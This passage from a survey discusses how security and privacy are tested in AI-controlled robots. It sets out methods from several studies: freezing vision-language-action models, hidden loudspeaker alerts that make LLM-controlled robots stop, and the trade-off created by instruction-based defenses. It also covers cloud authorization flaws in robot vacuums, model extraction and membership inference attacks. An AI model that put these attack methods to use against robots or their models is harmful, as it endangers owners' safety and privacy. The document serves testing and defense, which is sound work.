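*FreezeVLA* froze the three models in an average of 76.2% of trials. Most of its improvement over the single-instruction attack comes from using many instructions, while the search for resistant wordings adds 2 to 11 percentage points. OpenVLA also froze in 8.3% of trials with random noise, so not all of its 95.4% freeze rate is due to the attack's design.

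A model's freeze rate does not measure how long a deployed robot would stand still. The attacker in these tests has the model's parameters and controls individual pixels, which in a real home would require breaking into the robot's software. A printed pattern used instead would have to work from different angles and in changing light.

Wang and colleagues argue that freezing persists because a motionless robot keeps seeing the same view. This is plausible in an empty room, but in a kitchen the view changes as people walk past and the light shifts, so a tester would have to measure how long the freeze lasts and how quickly the robot recovers.

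Availability also depends on the rest of the robot. A separate program could detect that the joints have not moved for five seconds and restart the task or alert the owner. It would first have to determine that the task is unfinished, and Wang and colleagues warn that a frozen robot can look like one that is on standby or has finished. Judging progress from video is unreliable even without an attacker, as Google's test of its own planning model showed.

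### False alarms that stop the robot

Robots are meant to stop when somebody shouts a warning. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this with short spoken alerts, for example from a hidden loudspeaker. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the LLM controlling the robot.

The robot was simulated. At each step, one of four vision-language models received a picture of a home, a task and a transcript of the audio, and chose one of 25 actions, including "stop." The researchers compared seven sets of standing instructions. They call all seven defenses, but one is the ordinary set, under which the model treats audio as trustworthy. The other six included instructions to ignore all audio, to accept only registered voices, or to check each alert against the camera image.

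With the ordinary instructions and no alert, the models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. The table shows the results for the five most effective alerts. "Any disruption" also includes calling a human for no reason and acknowledging the alert instead of doing the task.

| Model | Stops, ordinary instructions | Stops, told to ignore audio | Any disruption, told to ignore audio |
|---|---|---|---|
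| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

Qwen's result shows why a false-stop rate is not enough. When told to ignore audio, Qwen rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it spent its turn acknowledging the alert. The attack did not cause all of this disruption, because Qwen often did the same with no alert. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of the 98% disruption rate to the attack. But their figures for Qwen's behavior without an attack are inconsistent. One passage gives 5% to 25%, and another gives 9.8% to 59.8%.

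The paper's headline stop rate of 98.3% came from Gemini at isolated decision points after three different alerts, although the introduction links it to conversations of several turns. Some single alerts reached stop rates of up to 100% on Gemini or Qwen under the ordinary instructions. In the four-turn conversations, the highest stop rate was 87.0%, for Qwen under the ordinary instructions. Different alerts generally worked better than the same alert repeated. Three different alerts stopped InternVL in 79.2% of trials, compared with 29.2% for one alert given three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different alerts as independent evidence, although all may come from the same loudspeaker.

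The paper's main finding is that every defense that reduced the attack's success also reduced the response to real hazards. It gives hazard-response figures for only one of the six defenses, the instruction to ignore audio, under which each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. It does not give the rate under the ordinary instructions, so readers cannot calculate how far the response fell. For the other five defenses, readers have little evidence with which to check the claim.

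### Does the conflict extend beyond instructions to the model?

There is a good reason to expect the conflict whenever the model has only a transcript. If a real alert and a false one consist of the same words *w*, and everything else the model receives is also the same, then

$$P(\text{stop} \mid w, \text{real}) = P(\text{stop} \mid w, \text{false})$$

No rewording of the standing instructions can separate the two cases. An instruction that lowers one probability lowers the other equally.

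The equation no longer holds once the robot has evidence that helps distinguish real alerts from false ones. Suppose an alert says that a motor is overheating, and a temperature sensor detects 95% of real overheating and falsely reports it 2% of the time. A robot that stops only when the sensor agrees would stop for 95% of real cases and 2% of false alarms, which almost eliminates the conflict for this hazard.

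Steinberg and Gal's results support the same conclusion. The robot rarely stopped for reports of hazards that a camera could check, but it stopped more often for a report of a fault inside a motor. The models stopped in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the owner's instructions arrived through a separate text channel, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when instructions and alerts both came as audio. They limit their claim to written instructions and leave open whether defenses elsewhere in the robot would avoid the trade-off.

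A robot's own sensors could probably confirm some hazards but not others. If a visitor shouts that a child is behind the robot, where it has no camera, the shout may be the only evidence. Real voice recognition could reject a message from a stranger's loudspeaker, but it would also reject the visitor's warning, and it might accept a recording of the owner. In the study, models told to accept only registered voices still stopped 57.8% of the time on average. This is weak evidence about voice recognition, because the models received only text and could not check a voice.

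The robot could also respond to every alert by pausing briefly to look around. A single false alarm would then delay the errand by a few seconds instead of ending it. An attacker could still keep the robot busy by repeating the alert, but this would make the attack easier to notice.

### When stopping is safe

These defenses assume that a pause is harmless, but that depends on the machine. An arm bolted to a kitchen counter can usually lock its joints safely, but staying still makes matters worse if it is holding a pan over a lit burner or has trapped someone's hand.

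A humanoid needs continual small corrections to stay upright. A simple model treats it as a weight balanced at height *h* above its ankles. If the corrections stop, a small lean *θ₀* grows as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight at 0.9 meters, a lean of 1 degree is still about 1 degree after a tenth of a second but almost 14 degrees after a full second. The humanoid can therefore stop its errand safely, but it can't stop balancing. A safe stop might mean stepping into a stable stance or sitting down, both of which require working motors.

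Cutting a drone's power is the worst response in most places. Without air resistance, a drone that lost power at 20 meters would hit the ground in about 2 seconds at roughly 70 kilometers an hour. Hovering is safer but lasts only as long as the battery, so repeated false alarms could eventually force a landing. To land, the drone must find a clear place, and the attacker may be interfering with the camera it would use to find one.

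The same false-stop rate can therefore lead to a late glass of water, a fall or a crash. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about SlowTrack, which caused crashes in about 95% of simulated drives. A car that responded to the delay by stopping safely would have failed to finish the trip but avoided the collision. Testers should report what the robot does when it stops and whether that response still works during the attack.

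The conflict also affects robots that stop when they lose contact with their operator. Suppose the owner's phone sends *r* "still here" signals a second, a share *p* of them gets lost at random, and the robot stops after *k* losses in a row. The number of false stops per second is roughly

$$r(1 - p)p^k$$

If a robot is sent ten signals a second and one in ten is lost, stopping after three losses in a row causes a false stop about every two minutes. Waiting for six losses reduces this to about one every 31 hours, but a real disconnection then goes unnoticed for 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3, so the robot must keep farther from people. Neither setting prevents an attacker from stopping the robot by jamming the signal for a second.

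### What ROS 2 security costs in time

Encrypting and authenticating these signals would make them harder to forge but would also delay them. ROS 2 robots commonly exchange messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard with its own security extensions. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that, over a million samples, average latency with both DDS security and a virtual private network (VPN) running was about 4.19 times the level without protection.

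Whether that is too slow depends on how long an unprotected message takes and how often messages are sent. If an unprotected message takes 0.5 milliseconds, the protected one takes about 2.1, which fits within the 5 milliseconds that Helix allows for each command. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives rates of 100 to 1,000 messages a second for controlling four-legged robots. At 1,000 messages a second, each message has only 1 millisecond, so the protected one would be late. According to the survey, combining DDS security with guaranteed delivery adds more overhead per message than combining it with a mode that lets some messages drop.

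*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured DDS security in a hospital monitoring system and found that it added a fixed delay to every message. The increase was clear for 32-byte messages over a wired link, but for large messages the time needed to send the data mattered more. If the same pattern held in a robot, security would add proportionally more delay to short motor commands than to large camera images, even though the commands have tighter deadlines.

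This is a poor reason to leave the protection off everywhere. A robot's maker could keep the fastest control loop on wiring inside the machine and encrypt the data that leaves it. The maker should then measure the longest message delays as well as the average, because the slowest messages miss deadlines.

Authentication does not stop an attacker from flooding the network, because the robot has to check each false message before rejecting it. If a check takes 50 microseconds, 20,000 false messages a second would fully occupy one processor core. The robot's own software could also add to the traffic. *When Discovery Becomes a Storm* (Choi, Lee and Park, 2026) models how ROS 2 programs find one another over Wi-Fi before they exchange data. When these discovery messages arrive late, the programs resend them, which crowds the channel and delays the next ones further. The model has no attacker,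 but someone who caused the initial delay might be able to set off the same cycle with fairly little traffic.

Models of normal traffic are a weak guide to how a robot's network behaves during a flood of messages. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) predicted message delays with an average error of 1.82% across 270 scenarios with different rates of message loss and other settings. However, its model leaves out the full queues, message collisions and bandwidth limits that a flood creates. A flooding test therefore has to run on the robot's actual network. It should measure how long the owner's stop command takes as traffic grows, and how long the robot needs to return to normal afterwards.

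## How is confidentiality tested?

To test confidentiality, testers have to find out who can read the robot's data and what an outsider can work out from it. Success rates and response times are of little help, because a robot may still bring its owner water on time while a stranger watches through its camera. The owner may not notice this breach, whereas she would notice if the robot froze in the hallway.

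### What a robot has to keep secret

A tester needs to know who is authorized to read the data before looking for unauthorized readers. The table gives one reasonable set of rules for the household robot.

| Secret | Who may read it | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials (passwords, keys and certificates) | The robot and the service that checks them | Pose as the owner or as the robot |
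| Live video and audio | The owner, and a support worker during a session she has approved | Watch and listen to the household |
| Map of the home | The owner and the navigation software | Plan a burglary |
| Telemetry (routine reports on battery, joints and faults) | The owner and the maker's maintenance staff | Notice that the robot has not moved for two weeks and the family is probably away |
| Task programs | The owner and the planner | Learn the household's routines or, in a factory, copy a production process |
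| Model weights (the learned parameters) | The maker | Build a rival product or search the model for weaknesses |

### One valid login, thousands of robots

In an access-control test, the tester sets up two robots under separate accounts and uses the first account to request the second robot's data, which the server should refuse. The tester also requests the first robot's own data to check that the server isn't simply refusing every request. A wrongly granted request proves a flaw, but refusals cover only the requests and servers tested. If a robot has a language model, the tester also needs to check whether it reveals secrets in conversation, for example by storing a fake door code in the robot's memory and then asking for it while posing as a guest.

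Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, ran a test like this by accident in early 2026. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he wanted to use a game controller to drive his new Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese company DJI. He wrote an app that used his own vacuum's token, a digital pass that identifies a legitimate user, and roughly 7,000 vacuums responded as if he owned them.

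DroneXL (2026) reports that Azdoufal's software collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The messages included serial numbers, the rooms being cleaned and the obstacles in them, according to El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة تسمح بالتحكم عن بُعد في روبوتات التنظيف DJI Romo وكاميراتها*, an Arabic summary of The Verge's investigation. Azdoufal could also produce the floor plan of a Verge journalist's home from only a serial number. He told The Verge that he had tried out the live video and sound with a friend. There is therefore direct evidence that he received strangers' routine data, but the evidence about their cameras comes from trials on machines whose owners had agreed.

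Published counts of the affected devices range from about 6,700 to more than 10,000, mostly because the larger figure includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers but have no wheels or cameras. In *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, Sims reports about 6,700 Romos in 24 countries, which other outlets round to 7,000.

According to El Balad, DJI told The Verge that improper access to video was extremely rare and that most of the activity it found came from security researchers testing their own devices. These claims concern how often people misused the flaw, not how many machines they could have reached, so both can be true alongside a count of 6,700. An outsider cannot check them without DJI's server logs. DJI said it discovered the problem in late January and made two repairs, on February 8 and 10. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security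 bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000.

### Counting Shark vacuums

A similar flaw affected a much larger group of vacuums from Shark, a brand of the American company SharkNinja. A researcher known as tokay0 described it on July 13, 2026, in a post titled *No Shark is Safe*. He took a certificate from a vacuum he owned, and Shark's cloud service accepted it as permission to communicate with other vacuums in the same region. *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*, by it4sec, recommends the post as a lesson in why one device's hardware matters to the owners of others.

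The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that tokay0 saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers in one region of the cloud in 24 hours. He took replies from 673,816 of these devices (44%) as a sign that they would run remote commands. He demonstrated access only on vacuums he had bought, including one of another model, whose live camera he watched as it drove around.

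Accounts differ on how tokay0 obtained the second figure. The Hacker News describes him as observing replies in the traffic, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes them as answers to a probe. If he sent the probe himself, he contacted strangers' machines, although neither account describes him opening their cameras. A reply also shows only that a vacuum had the command function, and not every model has a camera. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) quotes tokay0's warning that the exact number of affected devices is difficult to estimate.

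The second model's certificate was limited to that vacuum, so an attacker who stole it could not have used it to reach others, but the vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the first model's certificate. Reports disagree about how the two certificates came to differ. The Hacker News says the second model's firmware was several years newer, which suggests that SharkNinja had tightened its rules without replacing old certificates. CyberInsider says the firmware was older, which suggests that the looser rules came later.

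tokay0 says he sent SharkNinja the details in March. The company told Tom's Hardware in July that it had "completely addressed" the flaw, and *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the fix to July 20.

### Why encryption did not protect them

DJI said that its vacuums had always used TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for internet connections. This is compatible with everything Azdoufal found. TLS protects a message between the robot and the server. The server then decrypts the message, applies its rules for who should receive it, and encrypts it again for each recipient. TLS does not prevent the server from sending the data to a stranger if those rules wrongly include him.

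A server has to answer two questions about client *c*, who wants data from device *d*. Authentication establishes whether the client's credentials are valid, and authorization establishes whether this client may have this device's data. Both answers have to be yes:

$$\text{allow}(c,d) = \text{valid}(c) \times \text{permitted}(c,d)$$

DJI's server checked the first term but in effect set the second to 1 for every Romo it served. The number of devices a client can reach is then

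$$N(c) = \sum_d \text{allow}(c,d)$$

*N* should be 1 for a household with one vacuum, but for Azdoufal it was about 6,700. He never had to break the encryption, so longer keys or a newer version of TLS would not have changed that number.

End-to-end encryption would have helped protect some of the data. If only the owner's phone could decrypt the robot's video, the server could send the video to the wrong person without revealing the picture. But a cloud planner needs images of the kitchen to plan a route through it, so the maker's servers must be able to read at least those images. Encrypting the video also would not stop a stranger from controlling the robot. To prevent that, the robot itself would have to check who had authorized each command.

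The direct remedy is to limit each credential to its own device. Shark's vacuums connect through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS advises customers to limit each device's access policy to that device and few or no others, and it offers an audit that rates broader policies as a critical problem. The audit checks the policies themselves, so it can find excessive permissions that a tester with two robots might miss, but it doesn't show whether anyone has already used those permissions.

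DJI launched a new range of robot vacuums, the Romo 2, in September 2026. *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026) describes the launch as made with data privacy in mind. The two-account test would show whether the new servers keep customers' data separate.

### Searching apps for weak encryption

An app often holds credentials for the robot it controls. Anyone can download a public app and examine its code for secrets without owning the robot. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 507 Android apps this way.

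The researchers searched app stores and an archive using product keywords, and removed apps that only displayed manuals or did not control a device directly. Their software converted each app back into roughly readable code and removed common third-party libraries. It then used a set of rules to check the remaining code for outdated algorithms, unsafe encryption settings, predictable random numbers, secrets written into the code, and connections that lack encryption or do not verify the other party.

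The software found 12,975 apparent misuses, or about 26 per app, though a small group of apps accounted for a disproportionate share. Outdated algorithms and insecure connections were the most common types. Apps for drones and educational robots often had insecure connections, while apps for cleaning and service robots more often used weak algorithms.

To estimate the error rate, analysts checked 244 findings by hand and confirmed 197. The share of reported findings that are real is called precision:

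$$\text{precision} = \frac{197}{244} \approx 80.7\%$$

For a simple random sample of this size, the 95% range would be about 75% to 85%. Precision ranged from 64.4% for wearable devices to 87.7% for service robots. Wearables sense their surroundings but mostly do not act on them, so they are doubtful examples of embodied AI. Without them, precision rises to 84.4% (168 of 199).

The check covered only findings relevant to controlling a device, so the 80.7% may not apply to all 12,975. The study also gives no figure for recall, the share of real flaws that the software finds, so an app with no findings could still be insecure.

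A confirmed finding is also not necessarily a usable attack. An outdated algorithm matters if it protects a password, but much less if it is only used to name a temporary file. Li and colleagues therefore tried to exploit some of their findings. In an app for a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, they found an encryption key shared by every copy of the app. They used it to decrypt a recording of the robot's setup and recover the Wi-Fi password, then made a robot move without authorization. An attacker would have to be within radio range during setup, which happens rarely, but the stolen password would work until the owner changed it.

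Unitree acknowledged the flaw and, according to Li and colleagues, began fixing it. The researchers also attribute such flaws to robots' need for fast responses and offline setup. This is plausible, since one app sends live camera video unencrypted in a low-latency mode, but the code does not show why the developers made that choice.

App analysis can also reveal that an app encrypts data without verifying the recipient, so it may send the data to an impostor. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329*, a vulnerability record updated in January 2025, states that parts of the app for Ecovacs robots did not properly validate TLS certificates.

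### What the Unitree G1 sent home

Firmware analysis applies the same approach to the software on the robot. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) combined it with traffic capture to audit Unitree's G1 humanoid. They found a Bluetooth flaw that gives an attacker control of the robot, and they found that several G1s encrypted their configuration files with the same key. Someone who extracts that key from one robot can remove the outer layer of encryption on the others, although the researchers did not fully break the inner layer.

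The paper is inconsistent about how serious this is. It calls the G1's security architecture the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. A comparison table also lists the G1 as having no secrets written into its software, but the shared keys described in the paper contradict that entry.

To see what the robot sent to the manufacturer, the auditors recorded data inside the robot just before its software encrypted it. A recording made on the home network would have shown only the destination, size and timing of each message. Their ten-minute capture on September 9 contained reports of 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes, sent every 300 seconds. The reports included battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the status of its programs, and its use of memory and processing power.

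These reports amount to very little data:

$$\frac{4{,}550 \times 8}{300} \approx 121 \text{ bits per second}$$

The paper nevertheless gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the connection to the main server, about 8,500 times as much, and does not explain the difference. The higher figure could be a brief peak, a mistake or a flow of other data. Only a flow of other data would suggest that the robot was sending something like video, and the captured reports are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

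The auditors also found software for recording sound, streaming video to the cloud and mapping the surroundings in three dimensions. Their evidence shows that the G1 could send such data, but they acknowledge that their limited inspection did not confirm surveillance through these channels.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues go considerably further in their conclusions, calling the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, and the full report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), describes an "espionage platform." But a manufacturer would also collect regular reports on batteries and joints to maintain its products. The auditors can fairly criticize the robot for giving no notice of the transmissions, but they cannot tell from a network recording why the company wanted the data. The paper also recommends defenses based on security AI like the system it tested, which comes from Alias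 Robotics, the lead author's company.

The auditors say they reported their findings to Unitree before publication, and their paper includes no reply from the company. They could resolve much of the uncertainty with a longer capture in which they play a distinctive sound near the robot, cover and uncover its camera, and check whether the data leaving it changes.

They had stronger evidence for a different risk, that someone on the same local network could eavesdrop on the robot without using Unitree's servers. Programs inside the robot exchanged messages, including sound, video and laser scans, without encryption.

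### What encrypted traffic gives away

An observer can see the size and arrival time of even well-encrypted messages. In traffic fingerprinting, a tester records these while the robot performs known tasks, trains a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) on the recordings, and checks whether it can identify the tasks from new recordings. Gong and colleagues cite research of this kind on robot vacuums' cleaning times.

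The classifier's accuracy has to be compared with guessing. If the household robot spends 90% of its working time tidying, a program that always answers "tidying" will be right 90% of the time without learning anything from the traffic. Rare tasks are harder to identify reliably. Suppose one errand in 100 is fetching medicine, and the classifier recognizes 95% of these errands but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The chance that a flagged errand really involves medicine is

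$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

An eavesdropper would usually be wrong about a single errand but could still notice a pattern over several months. A good test therefore includes tasks absent from the classifier's training data, recordings from other homes, and a realistic mix of errands.

The G1's status reports would be a poor target for traffic analysis because they are nearly the same size and are sent at fixed intervals. A camera that sends video only when the robot is working reveals more. The maker could hide this pattern by sending data at the same rate all day, but if the robot works for one hour in 24, that would multiply its video traffic by 24. Sending data in fixed bursts adds less traffic but doesn't hide the pattern as well.

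We cannot infer from the vacuum result how much the traffic of a VLA-controlled robot would reveal. If the robot requests each new chunk of actions from a cloud model, those requests might show when it changes from walking to grasping. A VLA that runs on board sends no such requests, so the same eavesdropper could learn almost nothing from the traffic. Testers therefore need to measure the two designs separately. Encryption also does not hide the motor noise that Shah's team used to identify a robot's movements.

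### Can someone copy the model?

A thief can steal a model by copying its files or by imitating its behavior. Firmware analysis tests whether the files can be copied. The Shark researcher found his vacuum's credentials stored as ordinary files, and a VLA's weights would be equally exposed if a maker stored them that way. Any competitor can buy a robot that stores its model's weights on board, while a cloud model's weights stay on the maker's servers.

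Model extraction is the test for imitation. The attacker collects the original model's answers to many images and instructions, and then trains a new model to give the same answers. This is the usual imitation training for VLAs, except that the original model supplies the demonstrations. As with integrity, a closed-loop test of the copy is better than a comparison on single images. The test also needs a baseline because the thief could have started with a public model such as OpenVLA. The share of the original's advantage that the thief has captured is

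$$G = \frac{S_{\text{copy}} - S_{\text{public}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{public}}}$$

If the original completes 90% of tasks, the public model 60% and the copy 80%, then *G* is 20/30, or about 0.67. Reporting the copy's 80% without the public model's baseline would overstate the theft's success.

The time needed to copy a model depends on how the attacker reaches it. A server that answers ten requests a second would supply a million examples in about 28 hours. A physical robot that starts a new chunk of actions twice a second would need almost six days of continuous movement, and the examples would cover only the tasks it performed. An attacker filming the robot from outside would also lack its camera images and exact motor commands. Limits on the number of requests can slow copying through the server but do nothing against an attacker who already has the model's files.

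There is less evidence on the confidentiality of VLAs than on their integrity. VLALeaks, an attack in Liu and colleagues' collection, identifies training examples (membership inference) but does not produce a working copy of the model. The G1 audit, the app study and the vacuum cases did not test policy theft either, so they give no estimate of how many requests an attacker would need to copy a commercial VLA.

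## How is privacy tested?

A confidentiality test checks whether anyone can read the robot's data without permission. Privacy needs different tests because it can fail even when every reader has permission, as it did when the support worker recorded a visitor's illness in a marketing file. Gong and colleagues found that earlier reviews of robots with foundation models covered privacy less thoroughly than security.

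Researchers have tested what someone who receives a robot's data can infer from it, whether a robot's model reveals which recordings it was trained on, and whether a model acts appropriately around sensitive information. A robot can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a household robot that sends no data out of the home could still read its owner's medical letter aloud to a guest.

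### What a map reveals without pictures

Suppose the household robot sends its cloud planner a map of the open floor but no camera images. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, measured what an observer could learn from data like this. Of 120 scenes from AI2-THOR, a household simulator, they used 80 to train their attack programs, 20 to choose the best attacks, and 20 to test them. The observer could see everything the robot shared and knew the data's format, but never saw the images.

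The study covers three robot functions: navigation, collision checking and going to a requested object. For navigation, the robot shared one of three maps, none of which named objects. The metric map kept real positions and distances. The normalized map kept the shape of the open floor but not its size or position, and the topological map kept only the connections between points. The planner succeeded in all 1,000 trials with each map, and average route efficiency was the same for all three.

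The maps differed much more in privacy. Xu and Ayday distorted a copy of each map and tested whether the observer could match it to the correct scene out of 20. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The observer succeeded 97.0% of the time with the metric map, 78.2% with the topological map and 53.2% with the normalized map. The topological map was easier to recognize than the normalized one, although it contained less explicit information. In a second set of 120 simulated houses, the order of these two maps reversed. Given these mixed results, a developer cannot assume that removing more detail gives more privacy.

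The distorted copies came from the same map, not from a second visit by the robot, so these figures don't show that an observer could recognize a real home months later.

Other attacks tried to identify the type of room or object. Xu and Ayday scored them with macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the precision *P* and recall *R* of the observer's answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, so rare objects count as much as common ones. The baseline in the table is the score for always giving the most common answer.

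| Function | What the robot shared | Task performance | What the observer inferred | Attack score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Metric map | 100% success | Type of room | 0.736 | 0.100 |
| Navigation | Topological map | 100% success | Type of room | 0.558 | 0.100 |
| Navigation | Normalized map | 100% success | Type of room | 0.479 | 0.100 |
| Collision checking | Exact boxes without labels | F1 of 1.000 | Type of object | 0.704 | 0.002 |
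| Collision checking | Rounded boxes without labels | F1 of 0.950 | Type of object | 0.556 | 0.002 |
| Going to an object | The object's name | 99.5% success | Type of object | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Going to an object | Only the region it is in | 99.5% success | Type of object | 0.077 | 0.005 |

For collision checking, the robot replaced each object with an unlabeled box, but the boxes' sizes and positions still revealed what many of the objects were. Rounding these numbers to one decimal place made the objects harder to identify, but the observer could still identify the type of room perfectly.

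Replacing an object's name with a region worked much better, with no measured loss in task performance. If the owner sends the household robot to her medicine cabinet, the cloud planner would have trouble telling what she wants. The planner could still learn about the rest of the home, because the robot also shares a map for planning the route. Attacks designed to find private objects in the scene scored 0.913 regardless of how the robot described its destination.

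The result of a privacy test also depends on the strength of the attacker. When Xu and Ayday gave an attack on private objects only part of the information in the metric map, it scored 0.405, below its baseline of 0.444. With the whole map, it scored 0.928. An auditor who ran only the weaker attack might have concluded that the map was private.

### Whose recordings trained the model?

A robot's model can also reveal something about the people who supplied its training data. Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular recording was part of that data. On a VLA, a simple version works like this:

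1. The attacker obtains a recording that contains a camera image, an instruction and the movement that a demonstrator made.
2. The attacker gives the image and the instruction to the model.
3. The attacker compares the model's movement with the demonstrator's.
4. If the two are close enough, the attacker concludes that the recording was in the training data.

The score for a recording is

$$s = -\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_1$$

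where *a* is the recorded movement and *â* is the model's movement. A score closer to zero means a closer match. The attack works because developers often train a VLA many times over on a small set of recordings, and the model then reproduces those recordings more closely than similar ones it has never seen.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted VLAs to the simulated LIBERO tasks using half of the available demonstrations and kept the other half as non-members. They tested 10,000 single steps from each half. They tried an attack that compares movements and another that uses the probabilities the model assigns to the recorded movement, which requires more access to the model.

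The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. The table gives the true-positive rate at three false-positive rates, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. π0-FAST is a version of π0.

| Model | What the attacker uses | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
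| OpenVLA | Movements only | 58.3% | 70.2% | 79.7% |
| π0-FAST | Movements only | 28.9% | 72.7% | 91.8% |
| OpenVLA | Probabilities | 5.2% | 15.8% | 35.2% |
| π0-FAST | Probabilities | 95.4% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Hiding the model's probabilities would therefore do little to protect OpenVLA, since an attacker can learn more from its movements. Peng and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while the attack using movements averaged 0.923 for OpenVLA and 0.973 for π0-FAST.

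These tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, members may be rare, and false alarms then become a problem, as they did for the eavesdropper looking for medicine errands. Suppose a company used 1% of its robots' home recordings for training. If an attack has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of flagged recordings that really are members is

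$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.50}{0.01 \times 0.50 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = \frac{50}{149} \approx 34\%$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack would be right 98% of the time. If only 1% of recordings were members, Peng and colleagues' rates for OpenVLA's movements imply that about 41% of flagged recordings would be members at the 1% false-positive rate, and about 85% at the 0.1% rate. An attacker looking for rare members therefore benefits from a stricter threshold, even if it misses some of them.

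The attack is stronger when it combines evidence from every step of a demonstration. Comparing movements over whole demonstrations gave an average AUC of 1.000 for OpenVLA and 0.973 for π0-FAST. But this test had only 100 members and 100 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even if none of the 100 non-members were flagged, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate would be about 3%. At that rate, if 1% of the demonstrations tested were members, only about a quarter of those flagged would be members, even if the attack caught every member.

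Peng and colleagues emphasize an attack that uses only how smoothly the model moves and doesn't need the recorded movements. It was nearly perfect on OpenVLA, with an average AUC of 0.999, but on π0-FAST its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.66. The attack may therefore depend on something particular to OpenVLA.

All the successful attacks need the original images and instructions. When Peng and colleagues replaced the instruction with a generic question, an attack based on OpenVLA's confidence in single steps did no better than guessing. A stranger without footage of the home could not use these methods to reconstruct a kitchen. A former employee who kept some footage could find out whether the company trained on it. An owner who suspected that the manufacturer had used her robot's recordings without permission could also check, if she had copies.

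Peng and colleagues tested only the final stage of training, so their results don't show whether an attacker could identify recordings from the much larger collections used earlier. The attack's AUC on OpenVLA rose from about 0.50 before they adapted the model to LIBERO to about 0.80 after just 1,000 training steps.

Liu and colleagues' collection also includes VLALeaks, an attack with the same aim. Peng and colleagues do not use that name, but their work and VLALeaks could still overlap, so VLALeaks should not count as independent confirmation until someone has compared the two.

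### Choosing what to leave alone

A robot that tidies a desk has to decide what to do with a diary or a hidden present. Two benchmarks, each with more than 400 scenarios, test this kind of judgment. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) introduces EAPrivacy, which describes scenes in text, mostly in a formal language for planning software. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImmersedPrivacy, which replaces the text with images, video and sound from simulated homes, offices, restaurants and public places.

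| | EAPrivacy | ImmersedPrivacy |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 versions of 10 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 versions of 8 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Choosing the most suitable action | Best model correct 59% of the time | Best model correct 65% of the time |
| Protecting a secret during a task | Plans disturbed or revealed the item in 71% to 98% of trials | Best model chose exactly the acceptable actions in 51% of trials |
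| Who decided the right answers | Five PhD-level raters at a US university | The same raters' scores for suitable actions; the benchmark's designers for secrets |

Both benchmarks begin with a task in which the model must find a sensitive object, such as a social security card, among ordinary ones. EAPrivacy gives full credit only if the model lists the card and nothing else. A model that lists the card and three other objects scores 1/4. The average score fell from 45.8% with three other objects present to 28.9% with 30.

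Part of this failure has little to do with privacy. Of the 16 versions, 14 tended to take "sensitive" to mean dangerous or fragile and listed things like knives and glass cups. The mistake is understandable, since one of the benchmark's sample questions asks which items "are sensitive" without mentioning privacy. Models also had trouble with the formal descriptions. In a comparison of six versions with ten objects, they found the sensitive item 71% of the time in the formal description and 92% in a plain list.

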